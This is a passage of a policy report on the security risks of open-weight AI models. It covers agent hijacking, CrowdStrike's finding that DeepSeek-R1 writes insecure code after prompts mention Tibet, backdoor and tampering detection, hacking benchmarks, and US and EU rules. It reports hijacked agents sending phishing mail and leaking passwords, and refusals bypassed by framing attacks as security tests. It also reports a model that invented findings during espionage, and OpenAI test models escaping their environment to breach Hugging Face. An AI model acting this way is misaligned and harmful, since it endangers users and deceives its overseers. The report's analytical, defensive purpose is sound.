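CAISI also tested how well DeepSeek's models resist instructions hidden in the material they read, an attack that NIST calls agent hijacking. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulated offices, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Chinese open-weight models are not inevitably vulnerable to hijacking, since GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack that CAISI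 tried in 2026. Some developers seem to have trained their models to resist it.

CAISI has a stake in how these comparisons turn out. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the DeepSeek results as evidence that "American AI dominates". Because the weights are public, a European institute can download the same models and run its own tests, though it would have to write some of the questions itself because CAISI keeps parts of its test sets private.

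### Insecure code after the word "Tibet"

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) links security flaws in code written by DeepSeek-R1 to politically sensitive details in the prompt. The American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement banned in China. It tried 121 combinations of details and sent every prompt five times. Another language model judged whether the code had serious security flaws, and agreed with a human reviewer in 91 per cent of a small sample.

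According to Lawfare, 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote without the added details had serious flaws, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's share rose to 27.2 per cent. In one example, R1 wrote a secure payment program for a customer with no stated location. For a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords directly into the code, produced invalid code and said the result followed "PayPal's best practices".

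The model gave 250 answers for each combination, so 27.2 per cent means 68 flawed programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the usual rate. Chance alone would produce an increase that large in roughly one combination in a thousand, so it is an unlikely explanation even with 121 combinations. CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for several modifiers, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

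R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights without DeepSeek's app or API, it could rule out an outside filter as the cause, which a customer using the app could not have done.

The political answers and the insecure code probably have different causes. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, says DeepSeek covertly manipulates its results to match party propaganda, as the law demands. The committee is political and has a strong view of China, but the legal requirement is public and makes deliberate training on political content likely.

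CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training on party-approved answers gave words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Earlier research on "emergent misalignment" had found that training a model on a narrow task can worsen its behaviour across a much wider range of tasks. Sabotage is also an unlikely explanation because an attacker would gain little from raising the share of flawed programs from 19 to 27 per cent, and "Tibet" is one of the first words a suspicious researcher would try. A saboteur might accept a weak effect because it is easy to deny, but would probably choose a less obvious trigger.

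The insecure code harms a company that ships it, whether the cause is a side effect of political training or a deliberate backdoor. The cause does affect how the company should test, because researchers can guess which topics might show side effects and check those, but they have no such guide to a backdoor.

Distillation can pass these tendencies on to other models. DeepSeek also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and CrowdStrike found largely the same biases in that model, often in a more extreme form. A ministry that avoids Chinese models could therefore still end up with the bias in a model built on an American one, unless it checks what data later developers used to train the model.

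### Altered files

A download can also be dangerous because someone has tampered with the files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes hidden behaviour in the weights from ordinary malware in the files around them. Some older weight formats can contain code that runs as soon as an engineer loads the model. A holder can reduce this risk by choosing a format that stores only numbers, running a malware scanner, and first loading the model on an isolated machine. Some releases also include their own loading code, which a programmer should review like any other software.

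Someone may also change the weights and upload the altered copy under a familiar name. Two of the sleeper agents that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face, where a researcher had openly published them as test cases, but a malicious uploader would not disclose the change.

A holder can detect an altered copy by comparing its checksums with the values the developer published. Calculating checksums for all 1.56 terabytes of K3 takes about 26 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The published values should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who controls that page can replace both the files and the checksums. A digital signature gives stronger protection, because an attacker would also need the developer's secret signing key.

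A matching checksum proves only that the holder has the file the developer released. If Moonshot's original contained a backdoor, every faithful copy would contain it and pass the check. Quantised and fine-tuned versions have new checksums, so the holder has to record who made each one and from which file. This record also lets the holder use Khilar's method. If a contractor returns a fine-tuned model, the ministry can compare it with the original it gave the contractor, although an attacker who knows the method could still evade detection.

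### What published training data adds

A fully documented release such as Apertus lets an auditor look in the training data for the causes of the model's behaviour. If the model repeats a false claim about a border dispute, the auditor can search the training text for the claim and its source. If a scanner flags a possible trigger phrase, the auditor can check whether the phrase occurs in the data and what follows it. Some older detection methods also require the training set, which they search for poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for most models because auditors rarely have the data, but Apertus and Olmo are exceptions.

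Searching training data is much easier when the auditor already has a suspicion. If the documents in Apertus's 17 trillion tokens of training text averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 17 billion of them, and 250 poisoned ones would be one in 68 million. No team could read them all, and a careful attacker would make each poisoned document look ordinary.

The auditor also has to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Repeating the full training run would cost millions of dollars and would not reproduce the weights exactly. A cheaper test is to load an intermediate checkpoint, train it on the published data for that stage, and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. This could expose a developer who secretly added data at that stage, though a few hundred extra documents might change the weights too little to notice.

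Published training data could also help settle the question of intent. If DeepSeek had released the examples it used to fine-tune R1, researchers could check whether any of them paired Tibet or Falun Gong with insecure code. Without those examples, CrowdStrike could only infer the cause from the model's answers.

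## Misuse after release

A criminal can download Kimi K3 as easily as a ministry can. Once the model runs on the criminal's own machines, Moonshot AI cannot see the requests, close the account or withdraw the model. Some people therefore want developers to keep the most dangerous models closed. Their argument depends on five claims:

1. The model lets attackers do more harm than they could with the tools they already have.
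2. Its safeguards will not stop them.
3. The developer cannot undo the release.
4. Attackers gain more from the model than defenders do.
5. Attackers could not get the same ability elsewhere if the developer kept the model closed.

Few people dispute the claim that safeguards can be removed, since anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests and run it without filters. The other claims are harder to settle. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, where testers can measure a model's ability and attacks leave traces.

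### What a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools make possible. A model that writes convincing phishing emails adds almost no risk if criminals already have ten others that do. An assessor should name a specific threat, work out how serious it is without the open model and how well current defences cope, then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. Kapoor and colleagues found existing research too incomplete to show how much risk open models added.

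How much a released model adds to the risk of misuse depends on which other models a criminal could already use. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of writing exploits for software flaws, 8 points more than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, so K3 would add little for a criminal who could get one of those to help.

Comparing each model only with the previous open release is misleading, though it suits developers. If each new model adds a little risk, every release looks nearly harmless, even though ten in a row add a great deal. A government that cares about the total risk should also compare the latest model with a world in which nobody had released a model that capable.

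### How well open-weight models hack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. It gave the models 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises a data analyst might manage to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to get through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

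On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and because a model with the hacking skill for the next step may still stall when it loses track of a long plan.

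The models differed much more in cost. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts with Claude or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in each attempt, so the extra attempts would help mainly against easy targets. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both models always solved.

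UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The table also includes the average for the leading closed models, taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

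| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 11 of 32 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | None | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

The two institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate may be enough for a criminal who does not care which company they attack.

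Real networks are harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no staff or software defending it, does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and includes a route through that its designers left deliberately. The institutes also switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, so a criminal with an ordinary account would get less from those models than the table shows. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 may therefore be more useful to many criminals than the stronger closed models.

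Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios, Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of overall hacking ability.

Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", meaning that the victim only has to click once. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive the update, and anyone able to interpret the fix can find the flaw while users are still exposed. Skilled people could already turn fixes into exploits, so the marginal risk comes from the low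 price and the number of people who can now pay it.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Evidence of real attacks was thin until the autumn of 2026. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals, but this was only discussion. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, yet in September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

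That changed within weeks, largely because of Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it run an intrusion with little human help. A Chinese security engineer published it in August for testing defences. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that Artex works with any model, including Claude and GPT. But the FBI found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, on the copies that attackers controlled. The FBI explained that these models are capable and fairly cheap, and show no observable guardrails when the work is presented as security testing.

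In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An FBI alert, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that also used Artex, running it with DeepSeek and another commercial model. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within eleven days, and that CrowdStrike confirmed intrusions at nine of the organisations.

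These cases show that attackers use open-weight models, but it is less clear that they needed the weights. An attacker who uses DeepSeek Flash may be running a private copy or paying for a hosted one. Amazon found groups that stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for further thefts, so some attackers rely on hosted models. If attackers use DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek could add filters and close their accounts while still releasing the weights of future models.

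Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blames hacking programs such as Artex combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited and no tools that a typical attacker previously lacked, but that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

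On a narrow reading of marginal risk, this means the models added no new ability, but they could still make old attacks more likely. For example, a hospital with a forgotten password on an old server may have been safe for years only because no attacker had time to look for it. If software can look everywhere for a few dollars, the hospital's risk rises.

### Misuse of closed models

Attackers also misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent for espionage. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators falsely presented the work to the model as defensive testing. The model then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its output.

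| | Campaign disclosed by Anthropic | Vapor Panda campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Began or detected | Detected September 2025 | Began October 2026 |
| Model | Claude, closed | DeepSeek and another commercial model |
| Targets | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Intrusions | A small number | Nine confirmed |
| Reported by | The developer | A security company |

Models and hacking programs improved in the year between the two cases, so the larger number of targets in 2026 does not show that open weights are more dangerous. A more informative difference is that Anthropic could detect the campaign because every request passed through its servers. If the spies had run the model themselves, the victims and the companies that protect them would have been the first able to notice. Anthropic's monitoring still did not prevent the first few intrusions.

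Closed models' safeguards are improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can try again, but each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse and close the account.

### A release cannot be undone

AISI says releasing a highly capable hacking model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk persists because copies remain after the original is withdrawn, as happened with the program Artex. Its developer removed it from GitHub in October, after attackers had begun to abuse it, but modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 copies exposed on the internet. Model weights are larger files, but people can copy them just as freely.

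A developer cannot take back weights it has published, so if it is unsure how dangerous its model is, waiting is worthwhile as long as it can learn something in the meantime. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing the weights, which gave the British and American institutes time to test it and publish their results. Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 while it held back the weights for two weeks.

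Short delays like these allow time to see how a model performs in existing tests, but not what it will do with tools written later. Artex works with models published before it existed, so those models became more useful to attackers after their release. Further training can make them even more useful to attackers.

The risk from a given set of weights can also shrink, because an unchanged model keeps finding the same kinds of flaws while software companies repair them. In five years Kimi K3 may be of little use for attacking well-maintained systems, but old machines that nobody updates will remain exposed to it.

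### The preparation window

Open-weight models lag behind closed models by months, so defenders have time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability that has no working safeguards. AISI cites this preparation time as one reason to measure the lag.

Mozilla used the window in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Early access helped Mozilla find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 before its release, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the stronger model and the company's better methods for directing it and filtering out false findings. The Linux kernel project also patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single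 month, according to the head of the NCSC, quoted in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

A user is protected from a flaw only once the repaired software is running on their machine. Suppose a software company gets access to a new closed model on its first day and spends three months finding and fixing flaws, and customers take another two months to install the updates. If an open-weight model of the same ability comes out six months after the closed one, the updates are all installed a month before its release, but if it comes out after four months, customers need another month to finish installing them.

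Two things can further shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that a published fix can help attackers, so the weeks between a fix's release and its installation may be the most dangerous. Defenders also lose time when they lack access to the closed model. The export directive of June 2026 cut off British and European defenders from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while open-weight developers could continue their work. A country shut out for three months of a six-month lag would have half as long to prepare.

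### How long before an open-weight GPT-6 Astra?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the institute's hardest simulated network. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no route that its designers left open. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost per successful attack as $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

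AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Even so, the result is far beyond anything AISI has measured in an open-weight model.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Adding the measured lags to that date gives a rough idea of when an open-weight model might match it, but this is an extrapolation, not a forecast by either research group.

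| Assumed lag | Open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra at hacking |
|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, July 2026) | January to April 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI, October 2026) | March to April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI, for models released in 2025) | March to July 2027 |

The Last Ones is one check on this method. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 completed it in July, about three months later, a shorter lag than any in the table. But K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The lag to a first success may therefore be much shorter than the lag to reliable success.

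AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured was not a basis for predicting whether open-weight developers would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task, which suggests that the hardest skills take longer to spread. But the lag in hacking has shortened since 2025, and Z.ai now trains directly for these skills. A hospital planning its security budget should assume that it has until the spring of 2027 and not count on more time.

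### Hugging Face and the case for defenders

The best-known case of an open-weight model being used for defence came after an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards, in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems.

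Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading models over commercial APIs, but the suppliers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The log, including the credentials the attacker had touched, never left its control.

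Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it when it wrote this account. It later published a 23-page report, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers already use AI agents without guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give every defender the same abilities. His company's business depends on open models, but the problem he describes is real, because a security team cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an intrusion. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

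Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That would help a large company with a contract more than a small clinic that doesn't know about the scheme. It would also leave the attacker's data on someone else's servers.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. He told reporters, in remarks cited by The Next Web, that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face had engineers who knew how to run a large model, the hardware to do it and an alarm system that already used AI, none of which a typical hospital has. A hospital may also run equipment whose manufacturer has to approve every update, and each update may mean taking a ward's computers out of service.

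The NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, also expects AI to favour attackers in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. An attacker can let an agent fail many times, but a defender's agent can do damage by mistake, for example by wrongly shutting down a payment system. The NCSC considers programs like Artex easy to detect because they are noisy, which helps defenders, but it warns that later programs may be harder to detect.

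For now, open weights probably help skilled defenders a great deal and help attackers against everyone else. The NCSC found that basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. A government worried about open-weight models could therefore do more for its poorly resourced hospitals by paying for updates, backups and stronger logins than by giving them a model to run.

### Would withholding work?

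The last claim, that attackers could not get the ability elsewhere, is weak when it concerns a single developer. If Moonshot had never published K3's weights, which came out on 27 July, attackers would have had to wait only about a month for GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks as the best open-weight model at hacking. Moonshot's later cuts to K3.1 Pro also had little effect, because DeepSeek had published a model that did better on the same hacking test.

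If every leading developer withheld its models, attackers would lose much more. They would have to rely on old weights, stolen accounts, illegal resellers and jailbreaks, all of which they already use. Well-funded spies might still manage, as the group that misused Claude did, and a large state could train its own model. Criminals with little money would have more trouble, since they lose time whenever a provider closes their account, and stolen credentials stop working once the owner notices. Withholding therefore looks more useful against the many weak attackers than against the few strong ones. It would also take GLM-5.2 and its successors away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

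Developers of closed models may also be able to slow open-weight ones without anyone's agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests this would explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the answers available to copy would have shown little of that skill. This is a plausible guess based on an unproven accusation. Such protection is also limited, because Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking through practice in controlled environments, which does not require another company's answers.

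The evidence on hacking supports delaying the release of weights more than withholding them permanently. A few extra months let defenders install more security patches, and defenders lose little by waiting if a weaker open-weight model is already available. Delay helps less if only some developers wait or if defenders do not use the time.

### Biology

In biology, the fear is that a model could help someone without expert training make a dangerous pathogen. There is much less evidence about how much open-weight models add to this danger than about how much they add to the danger of hacking.

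In August 2025, OpenAI ran a worst-case test of gpt-oss in biology and hacking, using a copy fine-tuned for malicious tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this copy was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The copy might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

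That was a sound way to estimate marginal risk in 2025, but it provides little evidence about the models of 2026. The models used for comparison have since been overtaken many times, and OpenAI tested only its own models. Developers would have to repeat the test for each strong new release, and few publish anything similar. Z.ai, for example, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

In more recent tests by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. This shows that a capable model is available without effective refusals. The tests don't show how much closer the model would bring a novice to a weapon, because that person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill that can't be downloaded. A better measure would compare how far people get in a laboratory with and without the model's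 help.

The preparation window is also less useful in biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months even when it goes well. An open-weight model that could really help make a pathogen would therefore stay dangerous for much longer than one that finds flaws in current browsers. This makes it more important for developers to leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

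Governments can also learn about hacking from experience, because failed and minor attacks happen every day and show which models criminals use. They cannot safely wait for similar evidence in biology, where the first clear case might be an epidemic. Decisions about releasing biologically capable models will therefore have to be based on tests, and there are still too few public tests to show how large the added risk is.

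## Rules on releasing and using open weights

A government can regulate open weights when a developer publishes them, when someone uses them, or when someone changes a model and supplies the result to others. Only rules on use have much effect on copies people have already downloaded, and these rules bind only those the government can punish.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Copies already downloaded | Holders in other countries |
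|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on published weights | None | Unaffected | Can download American releases freely |
| US ban on Chinese AI in defence work | In force | The Defense Department and its contractors may not use them | Affected only as contractors |
| US disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion | Companies could keep them but would have to disclose them | Affected if they do business in the US |
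| EU AI Act | In force in stages | Still lawful, though some who modify them take on duties | Covered if they supply models or AI products in the EU |
| China's Announcement No. 48 | Draft, with registration already required | Unaffected | Depend on licences for future releases |

### American policy on publication

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict their availability yet. It wanted officials to collect evidence on the most capable models and to be ready to act if the risks grew.

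At the time, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so NTIA worried about who else would use them. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its report, warned that rival states could put American weights to military use on their own machines, where the developers would never see it. Those states would also save the cost of training, which would weaken chip controls. But American releases could also strengthen alliances and keep developing countries from turning to rivals' models. NTIA did not know how much open weights added to the military risk. Two years later, officials in Washington were instead debating what to do about Americans who used Chinese models.

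The Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights, and also any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

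The Trump administration has since encouraged open-weight models. It has applied export controls to chips and, in June 2026, to two closed models, but not to published weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government imposes them at the right chokepoints. Few chokepoints remain after publication, because there is no longer a shipment to license. A government would have to act before the release or restrict the chips used to train and run models.

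### Measures against Chinese models

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting Chinese models in the United States. Officials looked for ways to discourage their use without a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. They considered limiting government purchases, issuing cybersecurity warnings, and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Some Chinese companies seemed certain to join the list, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published that month.

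None had been added over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 20 November, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), said officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies, though that month's rule on renting advanced chips affects them too.

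Z.ai's case suggests that an Entity List entry does not block American access to a company's open weights, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes an entry as effectively blocking access to a company's technology. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet Americans can still download its GLM models. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. An entry could make a developer's next model harder to train, but it does little about weights already released.

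Financial sanctions could do more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. The strongest sanctions forbid Americans to do any business with a company. If Moonshot AI were sanctioned this way, a large American cloud provider that needed its agreement to host K3 could not sign or pay for one. It is less clear whether running weights downloaded for free would also be unlawful, and many companies would stop using them to be safe.

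On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a warning that accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The warning concerned how the developers built their models and placed no duty on anyone who used them.

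Congress had already barred the Defense Department by law from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The ban is in Section 1532 of the defence act for the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors may not use it either. The defence secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research, evaluation and counterterrorism, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 6604 contains a similar instruction for the intelligence agencies.

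This rule does cover old copies, because it depends on who made the model, not where it runs, so it covers a DeepSeek model on an isolated server in Virginia. Derived models are harder to classify. The law covers AI "developed by" the named companies, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Lawyers could argue about whether that includes a model like Thomson, which Thomson Reuters developed from Alibaba's Qwen.

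A draft rule for civilian purchases went further. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed the contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it would have barred contractors from using any foreign AI system in work for the agency, including components that non-US entities developed or controlled. That would have excluded France's Mistral and Switzerland's Apertus as well as DeepSeek. Industry objected strongly, and in June the agency published a substantially revised clause for further comment, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports.

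Enforcing any such rule requires agencies to know which models they use. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

### Disclosure and the House report

The newest idea is to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring this of companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. The aim is to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. When Reuters reported the plan on 20 November, it was unclear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

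A company cannot disclose that it uses a Chinese model if it does not know. Anysphere, for example, built its coding model Composer 2 on a version of Kimi, so a customer could have been using a Chinese model under an American name. On the day of the Reuters report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that treats such hidden origins as a central problem. After a seven-month investigation into how American companies use Chinese models, the committees warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

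Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of their 12 recommendations. One is an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models and other AI components in a product. Another would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. If Congress adopted these recommendations, a European company that supplies American agencies would have to trace the models it uses, so even an organisation that never deals with Beijing or Moonshot could have a reason to avoid Kimi.

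### Is a Chinese model on an American server dangerous?

Airbnb says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers, which keep its data separate and protected. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, replies that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

They are talking about different risks. Hosting a model at home protects a company's data and its access to the model, but cannot remove anything the model learned in training. The committees say a Chinese model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and the evidence on backdoors supports that possibility. CrowdStrike found flaws in code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote after prompts mentioned Tibet. The flaws were probably an accident of training, and they also appeared when the model ran on servers that DeepSeek did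 not control.

The committees compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison fits the cost of changing supplier late, but it is weaker on control. A telephone network needs the manufacturer's parts and updates for years, which gives the manufacturer repeated chances to interfere, whereas a downloaded model needs nothing more from Moonshot. A company that keeps its data and tests separate from the model can also replace K3 without removing physical equipment.

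The seriousness of the remaining risk depends on how the model is used. An error by Airbnb's customer service agent might cost a guest a refund, but the same model managing a power grid could cause a blackout, so a ban limited to sensitive functions is easier to justify than a general one. The same argument applies to models from other countries. A European grid operator worried about hidden behaviour in Kimi has no technical reason to exempt Amazon's Ergo, although it may reasonably trust one government more than another.

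### The EU AI Act

The European Union mainly regulates the "provider", the body that develops a model and supplies it in the EU, whether for money or as a free download. The AI Act's duties for those who provide general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

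Every provider must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Most must also write technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Open-source providers are exempt from these last two duties if their licence lets others use, change and redistribute the model, and they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

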